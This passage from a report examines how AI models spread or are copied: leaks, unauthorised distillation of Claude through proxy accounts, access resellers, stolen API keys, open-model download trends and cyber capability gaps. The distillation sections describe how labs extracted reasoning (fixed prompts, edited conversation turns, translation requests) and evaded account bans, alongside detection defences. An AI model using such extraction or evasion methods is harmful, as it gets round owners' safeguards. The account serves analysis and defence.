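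The most capable attackers are also the most likely to be missing from the list of known leaks. States in RAND's classes 4 and 5 can hide an intrusion and have little reason to publish what they take, since a leak would give the same model to their rivals. This doesn't show that any state has stolen a model, but it does mean that the six known leaks are better evidence about careless or boastful people than about the attackers AI companies fear most.

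## Who copies or resells restricted models without taking the weights?

Anyone who can send questions to a restricted model can train another model on the answers or sell access. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission, mostly through false accounts. OpenAI and the US government have made similar accusations. Many of the false accounts came from access resellers, who also serve ordinary users and criminals.

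### How abilities pass from one model to another

A distiller saves the teacher model's answers to many tasks, then uses software to adjust the student model's weights so that, given the same task, the student assigns a higher probability to each token the teacher wrote. The training minimises the sum of −ln *p* over all the tokens in the answers, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the teacher's token. A token the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the sum, while one it gave a 90% chance adds 0.1. With enough examples, the student often improves on similar tasks outside the training set.

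Distillers most want the teacher's reasoning, the working that many models write out before they answer. A student trained only on the corrected line of a program learns less than one also trained on the reasoning by which the error was found. Owners therefore hide or summarise the reasoning, and Anthropic has measured how much this helps. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October announcement, reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The difference of 8.6 points is the benefit of full reasoning over summaries. Measuring the whole benefit of distillation would also require the student's score before training.

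The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts linked to DeepSeek that had Claude supply such scores by grading answers against a list of criteria.

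A restricted model's safeguards do not reliably pass to a student model trained on its answers. Whoever trains the student chooses the examples and can leave out every refusal, and the owner's monitoring and account bans operate outside the model. Anthropic also reports from its own research that a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either subject, because general reasoning improves work in every field.

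If the distiller then publishes the student's weights, the copied abilities reach people who never dealt with the teacher's owner. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba has released some of those models openly, and repackagers have made dozens of compressed versions of one, Qwen3.6-27B. Banning Alibaba's accounts would limit further copying but would not change those files. However, the student only approximates the teacher. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios acknowledged in April 2026 that distillers do not reproduce the full abilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

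### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

Unauthorised distillation differs from ordinary distillation only in lacking the owner's consent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which "illicit distillation" is a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's abilities without authorisation. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a small Qwen model on a few thousand of Claude's answers without Anthropic's consent would fall outside that definition, so the company's figures are a poor guide to the number of small distillers.

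Chinese companies have a further obstacle. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a Chinese lab cannot simply open an account in its own name. Anthropic says the labs mostly go through proxy services, intermediaries that create accounts with false identities, fake or stolen credit cards and stolen API keys. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and the key is the password that identifies who pays.)

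### The public allegations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of obtaining over 16 million answers from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

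That same month, OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' China committee that it had evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distill its models and those of other American labs, Defense One (2026) reports. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and used third-party services to disguise where the requests came from, according to Just Security.

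In a memo of 23 April, Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation and promised that the US government would help American companies identify it, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). He named no company in the memo. In a separate post, he said the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxies. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The State Department then sent its diplomats a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and asked them to raise distillation with other governments.

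In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to US lawmakers. Lawfare reports that the letter described more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Reports of about 20,000 accounts may come from Anthropic's description in February of a single proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts. That network mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, so many of its accounts may have had nothing to do with copying a model.

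On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying American AI models. The agencies specified which models each company had targeted since late 2024 and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. MeriTalk reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity.

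Anthropic's September report, dated two days later, covers seven companies. The table gives its figures for five of them, along with those from February and June. Each daily average is the total divided by the number of days in the period.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | — | Part of about 24,000 |
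| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | — | Part of about 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | — | Part of about 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
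| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one network |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | — |

The two Alibaba totals overlap in May and early June, so they cannot be added together. The account figures are even harder to combine. Proxy services replace banned accounts, so a total over six weeks will be much higher than the number active on one day. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one account may have served three distillers.

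Anthropic says the companies used different methods. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, then converted the results into training data. Z.ai, which Anthropic calls Zhipu, ran captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up. Xiaomi resubmitted conversations between its own customers and its own model, MiMo, to get Claude's version of the answers.

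SenseTime bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it could have distilled Claude without opening an account. Counts of accounts and exchanges would leave out a company that used only purchased conversations.

### The replies, and how far to trust the accusers

The three companies accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and none of the seven seems to have published a detailed rebuttal since. According to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*, the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the White House memo as the start of "a new round of technology controls" and attributes it to American unease about Chinese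 open models.

Anthropic has an interest in the dispute. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February allegations to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. It described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

Other sources also support Anthropic's central claim. OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025, Google has published its own findings, and three US agencies have named several of the companies Anthropic accuses, although the agencies may have relied partly on what the American companies told them. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) found "strong evidence" that Chinese companies distill American models. Large-scale distillation therefore very likely took place, but the exact totals are less certain because every figure in the table comes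 from Anthropic.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

According to CyberScoop, the three US agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic said in February that the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Toner, by contrast, considers distillation far from the only factor. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before restricting models because of it.

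The number of exchanges alone is weak evidence of how much a copier gained from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that training on a teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, and that fitting those answers into a training process is a research problem. For comparison, it notes that the examples used to fine-tune Olmo 3, Ai2's open model, came to 20 billion tokens.

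If an average exchange yields 2,000 tokens of usable text, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report come to 0.3 billion tokens, or 1.5% of Olmo's set. MiniMax's 13 million come to 26 billion, somewhat more than the whole set, and Alibaba's 151 million come to about 300 billion, or 15 times as much. DeepSeek's early campaign was therefore probably too small to matter much, unless it concentrated on a few valuable skills, while Alibaba's was large enough to affect a whole family of models. These are upper estimates, since labs discard poor answers and used some requests for other work. For example, Z.ai used most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it over ten days in June to clean reasoning it had already collected.

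Some of that other work also speeds up a lab. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and study new model designs, and SenseTime used it to write the software for its distillation. The lab benefits from a model it had no permission to use, even though getting engineering help from Claude is not distillation. Counting this help as distillation overstates distillation's effect, but estimates of the total benefit from unauthorised access will be too low without it.

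Distillation also cannot replace the rest of development. A student model needs extensive training of its own before it can learn much from a stronger model's reasoning, and that training takes chips and engineers. According to Just Security, Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. The agencies date the alleged campaigns from late 2024, so Chinese labs were already following closely before they began.

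Distillation probably helps Chinese labs keep up in particular skills, especially programming and long tasks, but it probably does not account for most of their progress. No published measurement settles the question. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the US agencies have quantified distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

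### How Anthropic detects distillers

A distiller's individual requests can look harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which an ordinary customer might also write. The request becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts that seem to be working together.

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models trained to sort requests into categories, to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It uses other software to find accounts with shared payment methods or matching timing. It then tries to trace the suspicious accounts to one organisation and ban them together, since a proxy service can quickly replace a single account.

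Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports that new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same result as "10 to 100 times lower".

Anthropic uses three layers of defence against distillers. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit earlier parts of a conversation on the newest Claude models, because distillers used such edits to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Classifiers block other attempts to extract the reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged them for the blocked requests. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two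 hours after they began an attack.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If a lab extracts reasoning with a method the classifiers miss, the figures will overstate the reduction. Anthropic calls the evidence early. Distillers can also switch to a model with weaker protection. Anthropic says Z.ai did this when it wanted to copy hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3. It gave up on Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

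Strict enforcement also costs the developer money because distillers pay for what they use, so a developer that needs the income has a reason to look less carefully for them. Anthropic says it has refused traffic amounting to trillions of tokens and lost meaningful revenue as a result.

### What a false-positive rate of 0.1% means

According to 许, the classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Because they classify requests, this probably means that they wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. The number of innocent customers affected depends on how Anthropic uses blocked requests to make decisions about accounts.

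Suppose the 0.1% applied to accounts, and a company with one million accounts has a system that flags 90% of the distillers. The reliability of its flags depends on how many distillers there are.

| | 20,000 distilling accounts | 200 distilling accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Distillers correctly flagged | 18,000 | 180 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 980 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 15% |

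The system is equally accurate in both columns, but with only 200 distillers, innocent customers outnumber them so heavily that even a tiny error rate produces more false flags than true ones. A company could reasonably ban flagged accounts automatically in the first case, but in the second, most of the accounts it banned would belong to innocent customers. Successful enforcement can move a company from the first case towards the second, because flags become less reliable as distillers are driven away.

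If the 0.1% applies to requests and errors occur at random, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.999^1000). Banning accounts after a single block would remove most heavy users. But a distiller who sends 1,000 extraction requests would be blocked about 900 times, while the innocent customer would be blocked about once on average. If the company banned accounts only after ten blocks, it would almost never ban such a customer by chance.

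In practice, classifier errors are not random. A translation agency that works on texts about AI reasoning might trigger the same classifier every day and accumulate as many blocks as a distiller. Distillers can also spread their requests across so many accounts that none reaches ten blocks. Tracing groups of accounts to one organisation helps with both problems, because a real agency can prove its identity, and the payments for a thousand lightly used accounts may show that they are connected.

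Wrongful blocks can cost customers money even if they keep their accounts. Anthropic charges for a blocked request if the safeguard that blocked it has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If the rate were just under 0.1%, a business that sent a million harmless requests could pay for nearly 1,000 that Claude never answered.

### Who resells access

People in China call the proxy services "transfer stations". An investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk found them advertising on the shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram, according to *Free tokens for sale*, a blog post by Okta, an American company that sells identity checks. Some operate professionally, using software that distributes requests among many accounts and public monitoring that shows whether the service is working.

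A transfer station can charge a customer for Claude's answer and then sell a copy of the exchange to a lab as training data, often without the customer's knowledge. SenseTime's purchases show demand for such records. A programmer asking for help with code may therefore be supplying data to a distillation campaign, including any confidential material in the request.

According to Anthropic, some labs resell access to other companies' models themselves. It says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese model, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created the service to collect conversations for training. That may be right, but the service might leave out MiniMax's models simply because customers in China can buy them directly. A record of the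 conversations reaching MiniMax's training data would be better evidence.

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own models' work. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It says DeepSeek selected customers who used its models through certain programming tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. If the accusation is true, both companies were reselling access to Claude as well as distilling.

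These customers also lost control of their data. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with China's army, asked what was supposedly Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. DeepSeek passed on requests that contained working passwords for a Russian government database. In both cases the data went to an American company, presumably against the user's wishes.

Fraudsters also use resold access. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to keep up conversations under thousands of invented identities. Most of the accounts behind it were linked to proxy networks of Chinese origin. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre named illicitly resold model access as one factor behind a rise in attacks that use AI.

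Proxy operators are hard to count because one network may use thousands of accounts, and one lab may buy from several networks. Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some new customers for a government ID and a live selfie. The check makes false accounts more expensive, but it cannot stop a real person from opening an account and renting it out.

### Stolen keys

An API key is easier to steal than a model because it is a short string of characters that programmers sometimes leave in software they publish. Members of ShinyHunters, a loose group of hackers known for stealing data and demanding payment, searched for such mistakes. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys, according to Anthropic's September report.

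During several break-ins, the hackers took their victims' AI keys. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic also describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen keys.

When someone uses a stolen key, the model owner's records show a paying customer, and the victim gets the bill. Identity checks do not help, because the real customer has already passed them. The best sign of theft is a sudden change in behaviour, such as an accounting firm's key being used at three in the morning for requests about hacking. Someone who uses a stolen key becomes a reseller only if they pass the access on to others.

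### How restrictions create a market

When an owner refuses to serve some customers, those who still want the model will pay an intermediary who has access. Anthropic's refusal to sell in China created the demand for these intermediaries, called transfer stations. Many people get around the restriction, but it still has some effect because it raises the cost of using Claude and gives Anthropic grounds to ban the accounts involved.

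The US government tried a broader restriction in June 2026, when it directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive would have excluded a Canadian engineer in Toronto as well as a lab in Beijing. If Anthropic had kept serving Americans, any of them could have sold access to people abroad, and there would have been far more potential buyers than before.

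No such market had time to develop, because Anthropic shut down both models for everyone and resellers had nothing to sell. The controls ended on 30 June. By September, Fable was generally available again, but Mythos was still closed to the public.

Claude Mythos is therefore still attractive to people who resell or share access. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that outsiders had used it without authorisation. Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distill Mythos and no malicious hacking with it, but this covers only what the company detected, and outsiders may have used the model for harmless purposes.

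A reseller's offer of Mythos is weak evidence that anyone has obtained it. The buyer sees only the answers, so the seller could be passing off a cheaper model as Mythos. If Moonshot's customers could mistake Claude for Kimi, a buyer who has never used Mythos is unlikely to spot a substitute.

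## Is the number of these actors growing?

More developers publish open-weight models than two years ago, and more people probably repackage them. The numbers of models and downloads have grown much faster than the number of developers, and Alibaba alone accounts for nearly half of all downloads of prominent language models. Records on the other four types of actor are too sparse to show a trend.

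| Type | Number of actors | Volume of activity | Main weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing developers | Up | Up sharply | Few people record when a developer stops |
| Repackagers | Probably up | Up sharply | A few automated accounts make many of the copies |
| Leakers | Unknown | No sign of growth | Only six known leaks |
| Thieves | Unknown | Unknown | Thefts can stay secret |
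| Distillers | Unknown | Probably up until autumn 2026 | Companies are also looking harder |
| Access resellers | Unknown | Probably up | One reseller can use thousands of accounts |

### Two studies of downloads

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads. The remaining 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads. The records count each user's downloads of a model at most once a day, so a server that fetches the same file 500 times in a day adds one download.

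For most of their results, Longpre and colleagues also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps loading old models that nobody uses. In a revised version of the study, they repeated the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. The main pattern stayed the same. Downloads spread across more developers until 2024, then began to concentrate again in 2025.

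Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers for more than 90%. After the release of Stable Diffusion, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 grew from about 20% to more than half. This is better evidence that the number of active developers grew than a count of models would be, because people were using the smaller developers' models.

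Lambert and Brand studied about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT, from November 2023 to March 2026. They left out image generators and the small models that search engines use to compare texts. They counted every request for a model's files as a download, so the server in the example above would add 500 to the total. By their count, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025 and led with 1.15 billion downloads to 723 million in March 2026.

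Lambert and Brand give two totals for the same period, "over 3 billion" and 2.04 billion. The second is the one to use because it matches the sum of their totals for China, the United States and Europe. They do not explain the difference. A filter that removed unusual spikes only from the data up to July 2025 is a more likely cause than an extra month of data. An extra month would add far too little, since the nine leading developers had about 225 million downloads in February 2026.

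The filter also affects the growth rate. Filtered downloads rose sixfold, from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. If the filter removed the missing billion, and all of it dated from before March 2025, the unfiltered total would have risen from about 1.3 billion to 3 billion. Downloads therefore more than doubled even on the least favourable assumption, but the true increase may be less than sixfold.

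### Why China's share ranges from 17% to 73%

| Source | China's share | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 17.1% | Year to August 2025 | Downloads of new models of all kinds, without same-day repeats |
| Hugging Face | 41% | Year to early 2026 | Downloads on Hugging Face |
| Lambert and Brand | 56% | November 2023 to March 2026 | All requests for prominent language models |
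| OpenRouter data in Lambert and Brand | 72.7% | January 2026 | Text processed by the ten most-used open models |

China's 17.1% share is low mainly because 57.6% of the downloads were of models from individual users and international groups, which that study does not assign to any country. Without those downloads, China's share is 40%.

Hugging Face does not explain how it arrived at 41%. It may have left out downloads with no country or counted repeated requests. The public dashboard of Longpre and colleagues, which counts repeated requests, puts China's share of the 2025 downloads of new models at 44.2%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. The dashboard shows 2.7 billion downloads for China, more than the study's total for all countries over five years. Individual users and international groups account for only 21% of the dashboard's total, so automated requests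 seem to go disproportionately to models from large companies. The dashboard may also credit derivatives differently.

Lambert and Brand get a higher figure for China because they track only models from organisations in China, the United States and Europe. Their total excludes individual users and repackagers. China's share on the dashboard is also 56% if downloads with no country listed are removed, although the two sources cover different models and dates.

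OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many models and counts the tokens they process. A company that downloads a model once and runs it for a year adds one download, but sending the same work through OpenRouter adds billions of tokens. The dates also differ. Lambert and Brand's 56% includes the period when Meta's Llama led, and China's share of the downloads added in the year to March 2026 was 62%. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because its range of models and customers is limited and it attracts people who want models they cannot easily reach elsewhere.

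These percentages don't measure how many Chinese developers there are. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads in Lambert and Brand's data, or 82% of China's total. Without Qwen, China's share would fall from 56% to 19%, and the United States would lead by a wide margin.

### Are downloads becoming more concentrated?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 1 if one supplier has the whole market, 0.5 if two suppliers split it equally, and 0.1 if ten do. The table shows the index for Lambert and Brand's three regions.

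| Region | Downloads by March 2025 | Share | Share squared | Downloads by March 2026 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 28.6% | 0.082 | 1,150 million | 56.5% | 0.319 |
| United States | 177 million | 52.2% | 0.273 | 723 million | 35.5% | 0.126 |
| Europe | 65 million | 19.2% | 0.037 | 163 million | 8.0% | 0.006 |
| Total | 339 million | 100% | 0.39 | 2,036 million | 100% | 0.45 |

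Download volume grew in all three regions, while the concentration index rose from 0.39 to 0.45. With three regions, its minimum is 0.33, so the rise is larger than it looks. The index changes slowly because the totals include all earlier downloads. It is 0.49 for downloads added during the year alone.

The index for developers can move in a different direction from the index for regions. On Hugging Face, Qwen's share of the downloads of nine leading developers rose from 59% in December 2025 to 68% in February 2026, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Qwen's squared share alone rose from 0.35 to 0.47. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek had up to 75.6% of open-model tokens in June 2025, which puts the index at about 0.57 or higher. By January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% and Xiaomi, which had released MiMo-V2-Flash the month before, had 27.2%. If no other developer had a larger share than Xiaomi, the index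 was at most 0.27.

Downloads became more concentrated in one developer, while paid use spread over several. Much of the difference comes from small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights had as many downloads as all the models of Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, NVIDIA and OpenAI combined. Automated tests often load small models, whereas OpenRouter's customers mostly pay to use large ones.

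New developers can enter without changing the download figures much. The newer American developers that Lambert and Brand track, led by NVIDIA, Ai2 and IBM, had about 56 million combined downloads by late March 2026. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes a dramatic increase in the number of developers in 2025, while fine-tuners increasingly built on models from just five developers: Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek.

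One widely repeated figure overstates how concentrated downloads are. Hugging Face wrote in its spring report that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, 2,875 models account for that share. The researchers chose them by taking the top 200 of each week over five years.

### Developers that start and stop

Nobody appears to publish how many developers start or stop releasing open models each year. The table sorts 18 well-known developers by the year of their first open-weight language model.

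| First open-weight language model | Developers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | Ai2, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Tencent, Z.ai | 12 |
| 2025 | Baidu, MiniMax, Moonshot, Xiaomi | 4 |
| 2026 | Reflection AI, Thinking Machines | 2 |

The table lists developers that are well known today, so it leaves out any that gave up early and most small newcomers. It supports the claim that the number has grown, but it cannot show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. All four newcomers of 2025 are Chinese, which fits Hugging Face's finding that the number of competitive Chinese organisations releasing models rose steeply that year. The two newcomers of 2026 are American.

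Even the year of an actor's first release can be debatable. A research group at Tsinghua University published the first GLM model in March 2021, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, so Z.ai's start date depends on whether the group and the company count as one actor. People were downloading OpenAI's GPT-2 from Hugging Face in 2019, but Lambert and Brand call OpenAI the most recent entrant because of gpt-oss.

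Exits are harder to date because developers rarely announce when they stop. One possible rule is to count a developer as gone after 12 months without a new open language model. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark Open in October 2026. In between, it released Muse Spark only through an interface, according to Epoch AI's list of models. Under this rule, Meta would count as having left in April 2026 and returned six months later.

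The same rule would remove OpenAI, whose gpt-oss dates from August 2025, and Ai2, whose Olmo 3 dates from November 2025, unless they have released other open language models since. Neither has said it will stop releasing open models. If both count as exits, they offset the two entries in 2026, and the net change is zero. Under a 24-month rule there are no exits, and the net change is plus two.

Broader counts are all rising, but none of them counts only these actors. Hugging Face's number of users nearly doubled in 2025 to 13 million, though users don't have to publish anything. The number of public models grew by almost half between then and August 2026, partly because AI agents now create many of them. Developers stay on Interconnects' list of 270 organisations even after they stop developing models.

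### How many developers are close to the best closed models?

A developer that publishes a model two years behind the best closed ones adds less to what people can do than one that publishes a model only a few months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open model's lag as the time between its release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. If an open model comes out in June and the first closed model to match its score came out the previous December, the lag is six months.

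Epoch AI's latest overall estimate, from May 2026, is that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It combines the results of many tests into one score, on which the average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change as a slight widening.

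The table shows the lag for a recent open model from each of four developers, calculated from the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's list.

| Developer | Open model | Released | First closed model listed with at least the same score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | December 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |
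| Z.ai | GLM-5 | February 2026 | o3, April 2025 | 10 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 (397B) | February 2026 | o3, April 2025 | 10 months |

If "close" means at most six months behind the best closed models, one of the four developers qualifies. Two qualify at nine months, and all four at a year. In mid-2025, at least two developers were within the six-month limit: DeepSeek, with its May update of R1, and Alibaba, with a Qwen3 model released in July. The fall to one fits the slight widening of the gap that Epoch AI found, but one new release can reverse it.

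Z.ai reversed it in June 2026 with GLM-5.2. Using scores from Artificial Analysis, yaroslavvb found that the model was 3.4 months behind. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. Z.ai would meet a six-month limit on both measures, but a four-month limit only on yaroslavvb's.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a plausible range from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score were 148.4, GPT-5 would be the first closed model to match it, and the lag would be eight months instead of five.

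### Is the lag shorter for hacking?

Tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that the number of these actors is growing. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model only four months older, at hacking, while its overall lag was six months. In the full assessment, CAISI added that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro like one released five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company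 network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this test less weight because it has only a few such networks.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found the opposite pattern, with a longer lag for hacking (6 to 7 months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model) than overall (four months). However, the overall estimate dates from May and covers earlier models. According to Epoch AI, the hacking score combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit, a working attack that uses a flaw.

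The measured lag between models depends heavily on the choice of test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding known security flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits.

A model's size and general strength are also poor guides to its cyber capabilities. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest open model of the summer, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models.

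On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newer model matched Mythos 5, a closed model released in June, on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on its own service in October and published the weights in November, so the lag was about four months for users of the service and five for people who wanted the weights. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

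Another estimate falls in the same range. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and put open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder. It also found that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. With that lag, open models could complete tasks about half as long as those the best models could.

Most of these estimates put the lag for hacking at four to seven months. CAISI's comparison is the best evidence that this lag is shorter than the overall lag, because it applies both measures to the same model, but it covers only one model. AISI's figures suggest that the lag for hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026 and then stayed about the same.

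### Repackagers

Repackagers have become more active. In the data from Longpre and colleagues, quantized models' share of downloads rose more than tenfold between 2023 and 2025, and volunteer groups' share also grew. The number of repackagers probably rose too, since thousands of people began publishing adapters after the release of Stable Diffusion, but no study counts active repackagers by year.

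Counts of derivative models cannot show whether the number of actors is growing, because automated accounts inflate them and the totals depend heavily on how "derivative" is defined. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag.

A more useful measure would be the number of accounts each year that published at least one derivative with, say, 200 or more downloads. This minimum would exclude most experiments and abandoned uploads, and an account with 26,000 models would count only once.

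### Leaks and thefts

There are six known leaks, two each in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Three involved models that their owners were about to publish anyway. The other three involved models that the owners meant to keep restricted: NovelAI's image model, LLaMA and miqu.

Three leaks are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If leaks happen independently and at a steady average rate, the 95% confidence interval for the average number in this period runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the upper limit is about 14 times the lower. The chance of three or more leaks would be about 2.5% if the true average were 0.6, as would the chance of three or fewer if it were 8.8.

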